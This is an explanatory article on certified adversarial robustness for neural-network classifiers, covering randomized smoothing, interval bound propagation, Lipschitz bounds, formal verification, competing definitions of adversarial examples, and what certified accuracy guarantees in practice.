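# Do certified robustness guarantees match what real applications require?

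## What does a robustness certificate prove?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of one particular input. Researchers began developing such proofs because a change to an image too small for a person to notice can alter the class that a neural network assigns to it. A certificate shows that no change within the stated distance can alter the class, whatever method an attacker uses to search for one. Applications usually have broader requirements. The classifier must give correct answers on the inputs it receives in use, and the larger system around it must stay safe. How much a certificate helps to meet these requirements depends on exactly what it proves.

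### Classifiers, adversarial examples and norms

A classifier is a function F that takes an input x, usually a long list of numbers such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks. A network passes the input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score.

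Training adjusts a network's weights until it does well on labelled examples, but does not guarantee that it will do well on nearby inputs. Attackers exploit this with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) shows a network that labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after faint noise is added. The paper also lists physical attacks, such as patches on a stop sign that make a vehicle's classifier label it as a speed limit sign.

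A failed attack on a network does not prove that the network is robust. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an image of a handwritten eight using projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most harms the classifier. After 200 steps and ten random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image, within the same limits on how much the original could change, that the network classified as a two.

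A norm measures the length of the vector δ that the attacker adds to the input. The field mostly uses two norms. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a limit of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps at the same time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The perturbation ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x under a stated norm.

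### Local robustness

A classifier F is locally robust at x, for a given norm and a given ε, when

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The definition compares the classifier's prediction at x′ with its prediction at x and doesn't use the true label. A classifier that answers "cat" to every input is therefore locally robust everywhere, for every ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, explains that a certificate guarantees stability, so a model that is confidently wrong at x is guaranteed to stay wrong throughout the ball. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the predicted class, whether or not that class was correct.

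Local robustness leaves out the true label because correctness is hard to define in practice. Proving that an image classifier recognises dogs would require a mathematical definition of which pixel arrays show a dog. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone able to write such a definition would probably not need the network. Local robustness does not require one because it refers only to the network and a distance.

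A certificate is a proof, or a statement that holds with high probability, that a model is locally robust at one input. The certified radius at that input is the largest ε for which a method can provide a certificate. The actual distance to the nearest input with a different prediction may be larger. Methods differ in how close the certified radius comes to that distance and in how much computation they need. Most work in the field uses one of three methods.

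### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f and builds a second classifier g out of it. To classify x, one makes many copies of x, adds fresh random noise to each, runs f on every copy and takes the class with the most votes. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. In the ideal version the vote runs over all possible noise values, so each class has an exact probability. Let pA be the probability of the winning class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class at every point closer to x, in the ℓ2 norm, than

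R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB.

Suppose σ = 0.5, pA is at least 0.99 and pB is at most 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.326, which differ by about 4.65. Multiplying by σ/2 = 0.25 gives R ≈ 1.16.

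The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The only known fact about f is that it answers A on at least 99% of the original cloud, so the proof considers the worst case, which is the f that meets this condition and loses the most votes for A when the cloud moves. An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics shows that this f has a flat boundary between A and B, at right angles to δ, with B on the far side. Its share of votes for A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example this share falls from 0.99 to about 0.91 at distance 0.5, to 0.63 at distance 1, and to one half at distance 1.16. Any other f that meets the condition keeps at least this share, so A keeps its majority up to that point. The argument doesn't depend on the internal structure of f, so it applies to networks of any size.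 The bound is also tight, because for any move longer than R there is some f with the same vote shares for which g changes its answer.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it, in the following steps.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on pA that holds with confidence 1 − α, where α = 0.001, and use one minus that bound as the upper bound on pB.
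4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain, that is, decline to answer.

In the worked case, A would need roughly 99,100 of the 100,000 votes to support the bound of 0.99. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not constant. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on pA is only about 0.99993, so R is at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5.

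A larger σ raises that ceiling, but f must then classify noisier images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

The certificate applies to g, which is defined by the ideal vote. A deployed system has to estimate that vote from a finite sample, and it abstains when the leading class is not far enough ahead. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12% of ImageNet images using 100 copies per image and on 1% using 10,000. An attacker can also force the system to abstain at a high rate, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R can bring the vote close to a tie without changing g's class.

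The noise also determines which norm the certificate covers. Gaussian noise gives an ℓ2 ball. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives certificates for other kinds of noise, including a discrete noise for attackers who can change a limited number of coordinates by any amount. For uniform noise between −γ and γ, the certified radius is γ(2p − 1) in the ℓ1 norm, where p is the probability of the winning class and the norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

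### Interval bound propagation

The second method works on the network itself and uses no randomness. It starts from the perturbation ball and goes forward layer by layer, replacing each number the network computes with an interval guaranteed to contain it.

A network with one input x and two hidden neurons is enough to show the procedure. The hidden neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂, which equals the absolute value of x. The classifier answers "near" when y is below 1.5 and "far" otherwise.

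If x = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the input lies in [0.3, 0.7]. The first neuron receives [0.3, 0.7] and passes it on unchanged. The second receives [−0.7, −0.3], which the ReLU turns into [0, 0]. Adding the two outputs gives y in [0.3, 0.7]. The upper end is below 1.5, which certifies that the answer is "near" throughout the ball.

If x = 0 and ε = 1, the input lies in [−1, 1]. Both neurons receive values in [−1, 1] and produce values in [0, 1], so the method bounds their sum by [0, 2]. The upper bound exceeds 1.5, so the method cannot certify the input, even though y never exceeds 1 in this ball and the classifier is locally robust. The bound is too loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent. A sum of 2 would require both to equal 1 at the same input, but h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = −1.

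In a full-sized network the steps are the same. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its midpoint μ and half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b sends μ to Wμ + b and r to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, or any other function that never decreases, applying the function to both ends of the interval gives the new interval. Local robustness holds if, at the last layer, the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but in a network not trained for the purpose, the slack often builds up until the bounds are useless.

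### Lipschitz bounds

The third method asks how fast the scores can change. A network's score function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of scores by more than L·d. Suppose the leading score at x exceeds the next one by a margin M. A move of length s in the score vector can shrink this margin by at most √2·s, with the leader falling and the rival rising by equal amounts. In the ℓ2 norm the prediction therefore cannot change within

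M / (√2·L).

If L = 1 and the top two scores are 3.2 and 1.8, the margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is about 0.99. The scores come from one run of the network, and the designer can work out L beforehand.

Finding a good L is the hard part. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but usually one that is much too high. If each of ten layers contributes a factor 20% too high, the product is about six times too large and the radius six times too small. Designers therefore build layers whose constant is at most 1 and train the network to produce large margins under that restriction. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a constrained one on one small photograph. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but this fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07, while the constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24, so a large margin alone does not show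 that a network is robust. The approach also excludes some designs, such as the standard attention layer used in the transformer networks behind language models, which has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Smoothing is related to this method because it also limits how fast the outputs can change, but it does so through noise instead of constrained layers. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, for any f. The difference between two such functions can therefore change at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) by that rate recovers the smoothing radius.

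### The same property as a verification query

Researchers in formal verification treat local robustness as a specification to prove, as they would for software. A specification consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet, and a verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network satisfies it. For local robustness in the ℓ∞ norm, the input condition is that every coordinate of x′ is within ε of the same coordinate of x. The output condition is that the class predicted at x still has the highest score at x′.

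The verifier then looks for a violation, which is a point that meets the input condition but breaks the output condition. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a satisfiability problem. If the constraints have a solution, the program returns it as an adversarial perturbation; otherwise, the property holds. Gowal and colleagues treat the same search as a maximisation problem. For each rival class, they find the largest amount by which its score can exceed the favoured class's score inside the ball, and check that this amount is below zero. Because they work with labelled images, they use the label of x instead of the predicted class. The query therefore also fails when the network misclassifies x itself, though they still assume that the label of x is right for the whole ball.

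Queries of this form can express more than robustness. Katz and colleagues used them to test 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Which requirements can be written as such queries is a separate problem.

A certifier computes a radius within which robustness is guaranteed at a given input, while a verifier takes the radius as given and returns yes, no or unknown. Brau and colleagues point out that a complete verifier can be turned into a certifier by running it repeatedly in a binary search over the radius.

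### Soundness, completeness and cost

A method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. Interval propagation is sound if we ignore rounding errors, but the example with x = 0 and ε = 1 shows that it is not complete. Lipschitz bounds are sound and incomplete in the same way. When an incomplete method fails to certify an input, the ball may or may not contain an adversarial example. The sampled certificates of randomized smoothing are sound only up to their confidence level.

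Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because each neuron has only two modes, passing its input through or outputting zero. Once every neuron's mode is fixed, the network is a linear function and the query becomes a standard linear programming problem. In the small example, when x is positive, h₁ passes its input through and h₂ outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 1. When x is negative, the modes are reversed and y = −x, which is also at most 1. When x = 0, y = 0. Checking these cases settles the query, which could not be settled with intervals.

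With n neurons, however, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes. Each collision-avoidance network had 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in the network's size. Their method postpones the choice of mode, and often most neurons never need one. This makes verification much faster in practice but doesn't improve the worst case. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a faster approximation if the time ran out, and counted the image as vulnerable if that failed too. Brau and colleagues still regard complete verification as too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size.

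### Three uses of certification

The word "certified" can refer to three different stages in the life of a classifier, which Mangal and colleagues separate.

A certification method can be part of the training objective. For each training image, Gowal and colleagues compute the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the true class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound, and penalise the network when these scores favour a wrong class. They start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, and the network adapts until the crude intervals become tight. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, 8.05% of test images were either misclassified or could not be verified by the solver, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. Training this way makes certificates easier to obtain later, but each new input must still be certified separately. Mangal and colleagues nevertheless consider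 certification most useful during training, because the fast methods are too loose on networks trained without them.

Developers run the certifier on a test set of labelled inputs that they kept out of training. They report the certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies at a chosen ε. Speed matters less on a test set. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image and certified a sample of 500, which took about fifteen hours of computing.

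In deployment, the certifier runs on each input as it arrives, without a label. The system returns the prediction if the check succeeds and otherwise abstains or passes the input to a person. The ball now surrounds the input that arrived, which an attacker may already have altered. If the check succeeds and the original lay within ε of that input, the classifier would have given the original the same class. Because the check has to keep pace with the inputs, Mangal and colleagues rule out smoothing and constraint solving at this stage. They favour Lipschitz bounds, for which the constant is computed in advance and each certificate takes a single run of the network.

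## Does a certificate show that the prediction is correct?

No, a certificate shows only that the classifier returns the same class throughout the perturbation ball, and that class may be wrong. The class is correct throughout the ball only if it is correct at the centre and the true label stays the same across the ball, and the certificate doesn't establish either condition.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

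Definitions of adversarial examples differ in how they use the true label. Let h be the classifier and c the function that gives each input its true label. An attacker replaces x with some x′ in the perturbation ball around x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what they compare with the new prediction h(x′).

- Under the prediction-change definition, the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ h(x). The true label plays no part.
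- Under the corrupted-instance definition, it succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's task is to recover the true label of the original input from an altered copy.
- Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), which means that the classifier is wrong about the input it actually receives. The error region is the set of all inputs on which h and c differ.

A classifier is robust at x in one of these senses if no x′ in the ball lets the attacker succeed in that sense. Certificates rule out prediction changes. Recent work on certified defences, such as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), and on formal verification, such as *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), still defines the property to be proved as an unchanged prediction throughout the ball. Some verification papers instead require the network to return a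 fixed label y throughout the ball, as Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) noted in their survey, *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. If y is the true label of x, such a proof also rules out corrupted-instance attacks.

Learning theory has its own names for two of these notions. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls a classifier exact in the ball if h(x′) = c(x′) for every x′ in it, so that no error-region attack exists. It calls the classifier constant in the ball if h(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in it, so that no corrupted-instance attack exists. The name "constant" is slightly misleading, because the definition also requires the label to be correct at x, which is itself in the ball. Certified accuracy counts the test inputs at which a method has proved that the classifier is constant in this stronger sense, using the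 labels in the test set.

### The two premises

Diochnos and colleagues name two assumptions under which the definitions agree. Initial correctness means that h(x) = c(x). Truth proximity means that c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in the ball. Together with a certificate they give, for every x′ in the ball,

h(x′) = h(x) = c(x) = c(x′).

A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same prediction at every point x′ in the ball around x, so h(x′) = h(x). If the prediction at x is correct, h(x) = c(x), and the true label is the same throughout the ball, c(x) = c(x′) (truth proximity), then the classifier is correct at every point in the ball.

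Both premises are necessary. Suppose that an input x has a certificate and that h is right throughout the ball. Since x is in the ball, h(x) = c(x), which is initial correctness. For any other x′ in the ball, c(x′) = h(x′) = h(x) = c(x), which is truth proximity. So for a certified input, h is right everywhere in the ball exactly when both premises hold.

A certificate shows that the classifier h gives the same prediction everywhere in the ball. If we assume only that h is right at the original input (initial correctness), it may still be wrong at points in the ball where the true label c differs. If we instead assume only that c is constant in the ball (truth proximity), h is either right everywhere in the ball or wrong everywhere.

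Truth proximity also explains why stability is worth proving. If the true label is the same across the ball but the classifier's prediction changes, the classifier must be wrong somewhere in the ball. So when the true label is constant, stability is necessary but not sufficient for correctness across the ball. This supports Mangal and colleagues, who argue that robustness within norm balls is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. If the true label changes inside the ball, a classifier that is right everywhere in it must change its prediction too, so no sound method can certify it there.

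### An example on a line

Suppose inputs are single numbers. The true label is positive for inputs above 0 and negative otherwise, while the classifier returns positive for inputs above 0.3 and negative otherwise. The error region runs from just above 0 up to and including 0.3.

At x = 0.1 the true label is positive, but the classifier predicts negative. It predicts negative on the whole interval from −0.1 to 0.3, and the nearest inputs with a different prediction lie just above 0.3. A certifier can therefore correctly issue a radius of 0.2 for this wrong prediction.

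At x = −0.2, the true label and the prediction are both negative. With ε = 0.4, the ball runs from −0.6 to 0.2, and the prediction is negative throughout. But the true label is positive between 0 and 0.2, so the classifier is wrong on that quarter of the ball.

| Definition of success | x = 0.1, ε = 0.2 | x = −0.2, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | No attack succeeds | No attack succeeds |
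| Corrupted instance | Every x′ succeeds, even x itself | No attack succeeds |
| Error region | Every x′ above 0 succeeds, even x itself | Every x′ above 0 succeeds |

Initial correctness fails at 0.1. Truth proximity also fails there, because the ball reaches below 0. The corrupted-instance definition therefore counts x′ = −0.05 as a successful attack even though the classifier labels that input correctly. At −0.2, only truth proximity fails. That point would count towards certified accuracy at ε = 0.4, but an attacker could still get a wrong answer by moving the input to 0.1.

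Replacing the faulty classifier with a perfect one, which returns positive above 0, removes every error but reduces the certified radius at −0.2. The faulty classifier has a radius of 0.5 at that point, while the perfect classifier's cannot exceed 0.2 because its prediction changes at 0.

### How far apart the definitions can be

Diochnos and colleagues measured the differences on a simple learning problem. The inputs are strings of n random bits. A monotone conjunction returns positive when every bit on a certain list, such as bits 1, 5 and 8, equals 1. The true rule c and the learned rule h are both monotone conjunctions, with lists of length |c| and |h|. Robustness is the average number of bits an attacker must flip to succeed.

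Under the prediction-change definition, the average robustness is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|). About half of the bits on h's list are 0 in a random string, and the attacker has to set all of them to 1 before h returns positive. The small extra term comes from the rare strings that h already labels positive, where one flip changes the prediction. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the average lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. The length of the true rule, c, appears in neither result, but it matters under the error-region definition. If h and c differ, the average lies between one sixteenth of the shorter list's length and that length plus one. If they are the same rule, no error exists and the robustness is infinite.

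They then ran an experiment with n = 100 and a standard algorithm called FIND-S. The algorithm starts with all 100 bits on its list and deletes a bit whenever that bit is 0 in a positive training example. Each run used 7,232 training examples, and they averaged the results over 500 runs for each length of the true rule.

If the true rule has 20 bits, only about one string in a million is positive, so the training set almost never contains one. The algorithm then keeps all 100 bits, and its rule returns negative on practically every string. Its ordinary error is below 0.01% because nearly every string is negative. An attacker needs about 50 flips to change the rule's prediction, and the corrupted-instance figure is almost the same. But the attacker needs only about 10 flips, half the true rule's length, to make the prediction wrong. Setting the ten or so zeros among the true rule's bits to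 1 makes the true label positive, while the learned rule still returns negative because some of the other 80 bits are 0. Stability therefore overstates the rule's robustness by a factor of about five.

The prediction-change formula can also understate robustness to errors. When the true rule had between one and eight bits, FIND-S recovered it exactly, so no attacker could cause an error. Yet when the rule had eight bits, the formula gives a robustness of only about 4.

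A second algorithm, which learns rules of at most eight bits, gave nearly equal values under all three definitions when the true rule had 20 bits or more. The attacker can satisfy the short learned rule by flipping a few bits, but the longer true rule usually stays unsatisfied, so a changed prediction is usually also wrong. Even within one simple problem, how well stability matches correctness depends on the kind of mistake a classifier makes. Random bit strings are very different from photographs, so the size of these gaps does not carry over to image classifiers.

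### A classifier that certifies every input

Randomized smoothing, too, can certify a classifier that gives every input the same answer. Cullen and colleagues describe one that ignores its input and outputs classes at random, with the same class winning everywhere with an expected vote of 0.75. With votes of 0.75 and 0.25, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of about 0.67σ, or 0.34 when σ = 0.5. These certificates are valid because the prediction never changes at any distance. But with ten equally common classes, the classifier would be right only one time in ten.

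The example illustrates their Theorem 1, that a certificate of size ε at x may belong to the correct class or to an incorrect one, so the certificate alone does not show whether x is an adversarial example. If x is a clean, correctly classified input, the radius bounds the distance to an adversarial example or to a genuine boundary between classes. If x is itself an adversarial example, the radius may bound the distance back to the correct class or to another wrong one. The common description of a certificate as a distance to the nearest adversarial example therefore assumes that the true class of x is known.

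The theorem concerns what is possible, not how often it happens. Adversarial examples tend to lie near decision boundaries, so their certificates might usually be smaller than those of clean inputs. Cullen and colleagues accept that this difference could help rank inputs by risk, but call it a heuristic without theoretical backing. In their view, only a missing certificate provides reliable information. Attackers can also search for wrongly labelled inputs that receive certificates.

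Optimising for stability can favour a constant classifier over the true rule. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) proves this for monotone conjunctions on random bits when the attacker may flip one bit. Suppose the true rule labels a string positive only when three particular bits are all 1. One flip can change the true label if all three bits are 1 or exactly one of them is 0, so the true rule fails the constant-in-the-ball test on 50% of inputs. A classifier that always returns negative fails only when all three bits are 1, which is 12.5% of inputs. Once the attacker's budget covers the whole space, a constant classifier is the best by this test, while the true rule is still the best by the exact-in-the-ball test.

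The value of stability also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, relates the two for a given kind of noise. Let A be the classifier's accuracy without noise and S the share of its predictions that the noise leaves unchanged. The share of noisy inputs that receive the original's true label is then

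AS + (1 − A)(1 − S).

With two classes, this holds when right and wrong predictions are equally stable. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, increasing S from 0.7 to 1 raises the share from 66% to 90%. For one with 40% accuracy, the same increase lowers the share from 46% to 40%, because the noise no longer turns wrong answers into right ones.

### Why researchers still certify stability

Researchers can check stability without knowing the true labels of points outside their dataset. A prediction-change test needs only the classifier. A constant-in-the-ball test also needs the true label of x, which a labelled dataset supplies. An exact-in-the-ball test needs the true label of every point in the ball, which is why Liu sets aside the error-region definition.

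There are usually far too many labels to check. For a string of 100 bits and an attacker who can flip up to ten, the ball contains about 19 trillion strings. If the inputs are made of real numbers, the ball contains infinitely many. A verifier can still reason about h on an infinite ball because the network is a known formula, but the true label usually has no such formula. Initial correctness is no easier to establish when the model is in use. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require having the true label when the model makes its prediction, and that no current approach comes close to providing it.

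Gourdeau and colleagues show that the difficulty affects training as well as checking. Suppose that the true label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and that the two bits are equal in all naturally occurring inputs. Both rules then fit every training example. An attacker who flips one of the two bits produces an input on which the rules disagree, and the learner cannot tell from any amount of data which rule is right. Whatever classifier the learner chooses, its exact-in-the-ball error is at least one half under one of the two rules. More generally, they show that without assumptions about how inputs are distributed, random labelled examples are never enough to learn an exact-in-the-ball classifier for any non-trivial problem, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. Learners can obtain such general guarantees for the constant-in-the-ball definition, because the label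 of x determines what the classifier should return on the whole ball.

Diochnos and colleagues define robustness by the error region and allow the other two definitions as approximations when true labels are unavailable. Some later work follows them. For example, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) compares the prediction with the true label at the altered point, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial perturbations.

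The approximation is often good. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that the three definitions nearly coincide when a classifier is highly accurate and perturbations are small, since both premises then hold for almost every input. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, likewise expect the definitions to agree in natural settings such as image classification. But their agreement depends on the images and on ε. Gourdeau considers it generally safe to assume well-separated classes for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of things such as boats and dogs. The assumption is less safe for MNIST's handwritten digits, where a three can easily become an eight.

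## What does certified accuracy promise once a classifier is in use?

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test inputs that a classifier gets right and for which a certifier proves local robustness at a chosen ε. If the true label stays the same within ε of each input, this share is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy on the test set against any attacker who can move inputs by at most ε. Because it is an average over many inputs, a user cannot use it to determine whether a particular answer is right.

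### Current figures

Certified accuracy excludes inputs that the classifier gets wrong, however large their certified radius, and inputs at which the classifier is robust but the certifier fails to prove it. It equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows.

The table gives some of the best recent results from methods whose certificates involve no randomness. For the ℓ∞ norm, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trained each network with interval bound propagation while also training it to imitate a "teacher" network trained on attacked images. For the ℓ2 norm, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) enlarged a Lipschitz-bounded design to as many as two billion weights.

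| Dataset | Norm and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.0% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
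| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

Other methods exceed two of these figures. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, an older Lipschitz-bounded design called SortNet reaches 40.4%, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) treats Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders in that setting. On ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1, randomized smoothing does much better, though its certificates hold only with high probability. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 45% for a smoothing method from 2020 and ranks methods that use diffusion models higher still. These methods use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy of the image before it is classified. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025)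 also describes this approach as the state of the art.

A low certified accuracy may reflect the certifier's limits more than the classifier's. The teacher network that Melis and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 had an ordinary accuracy of 73.6%. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on 42.0% of images. Their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, so they put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero. The share of images on which the teacher is both right and robust could therefore be between zero and 42.0%. The network that learned from it withstood AutoAttack on 36.7% of images, and the verifier proved robustness for 35.8%, so the share for that network is known to within a percentage point.

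### A lower limit on accuracy under attack

Mangal and colleagues state the general guarantee in Theorem 5.3. Let D be the distribution of original inputs. As before, h is the classifier and c gives each input its true label. An attacker replaces every x with x + δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and may choose δ by any rule, including a random one. Accuracy under attack is the probability that h(x + δ) = c(x + δ). If c is constant in the ball around every input that D can produce, then accuracy under attack is at least the certified accuracy on D, whatever rule the attacker uses.

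The proof takes five steps:

accuracy under attack

= P[h(x + δ) = c(x + δ)]

= P[h(x + δ) = c(x)]

≥ P[h(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in the ball around x]

≥ P[h(x) = c(x) and the certifier succeeds at x]

= certified accuracy.

Replacing c(x + δ) with c(x) relies on the assumption about true labels. The first inequality holds because a classifier that returns c(x) on the whole ball also returns it at the point the attacker picks. The second holds because a certificate at x means that the classifier makes the same prediction on the whole ball.

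The proof needs the assumption only to replace c(x + δ) with c(x). Without it, the remaining steps still prove that the classifier returns the original input's label at least as often as certified accuracy indicates. That guarantee is enough for a task such as reading a number plate through camera noise, where the goal is to recover the original's label.

Mangal and colleagues also list a condition called ε-separability, which requires any two inputs that D can produce and that have different true labels to lie at least 2ε apart. The proof never uses this condition, and the assumption about constant labels already implies it. Suppose that x and x′ have different true labels and lie no more than 2ε apart. Their midpoint is then within ε of both. If the midpoint is itself a possible input, it must have the labels of both x and x′, because c is constant in the ball around each, and this is a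 contradiction.

The converse doesn't hold. Suppose inputs are numbers, the true label changes at 0, D produces only −1 and 0.1, and ε = 0.4. The two inputs are 1.1 apart, which is more than 2ε = 0.8, so separability holds. But the ball around 0.1 runs from −0.3 to 0.5 and contains points with both labels. Measuring distances between the classes in a dataset can therefore refute the theorem's assumption but not establish it.

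### From a test set to a guarantee

The theorem concerns certified accuracy over the whole distribution D, which developers can only estimate from a test set. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality for the difference. Each test input contributes either 1 or 0 to the count. If the test set consists of n independent draws from D, the probability that the measured share exceeds the true one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

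t = √(ln 20 / 2n).

For 500 images, t is about 0.055, so a measured certified accuracy of 60% supports a claim of about 54.5% with 95% confidence. For 10,000 images, t is about 0.012, and the same measurement supports a claim of about 58.8%.

The calculation is valid only if the developers chose the network before looking at the test results. If they train ten networks and report the best, the bound has to hold for all ten at once, so ln 20 becomes ln 200 and the 500 images support only about 52.7%.

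Choosing among several training runs can change certified accuracy substantially. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports an experiment with ten networks per dataset that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The experimenters gave a leading verifier five minutes for each of 100 test inputs. On MNIST, the networks' ordinary accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of inputs that the verifier could certify at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks sort by whether they show frost, the standard deviation of the certified share reached 11.8 points. In 11 papers that propose better certified methods, the largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of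 the 11 gave confidence intervals.

The comparison with those 11 papers is weaker than it looks, because the ten networks were trained without any attempt to make them certifiable. The ε on MNIST was also far below the 0.3 that certified training handles, and it was in the range where results change fastest. The average certified share dropped from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so networks with slightly different robustness got very different scores. Networks trained for certification may vary less. Melis and colleagues report two results for their method on CIFAR-10 with the same training settings, which were 65.08% and 65.20% at 2/255, and 35.84% and 35.60% at 8/255. Two results are weak evidence, but the gap of 0.24 points at 8/255 is close to the method's 0.32-point lead over the best earlier ReLU network.

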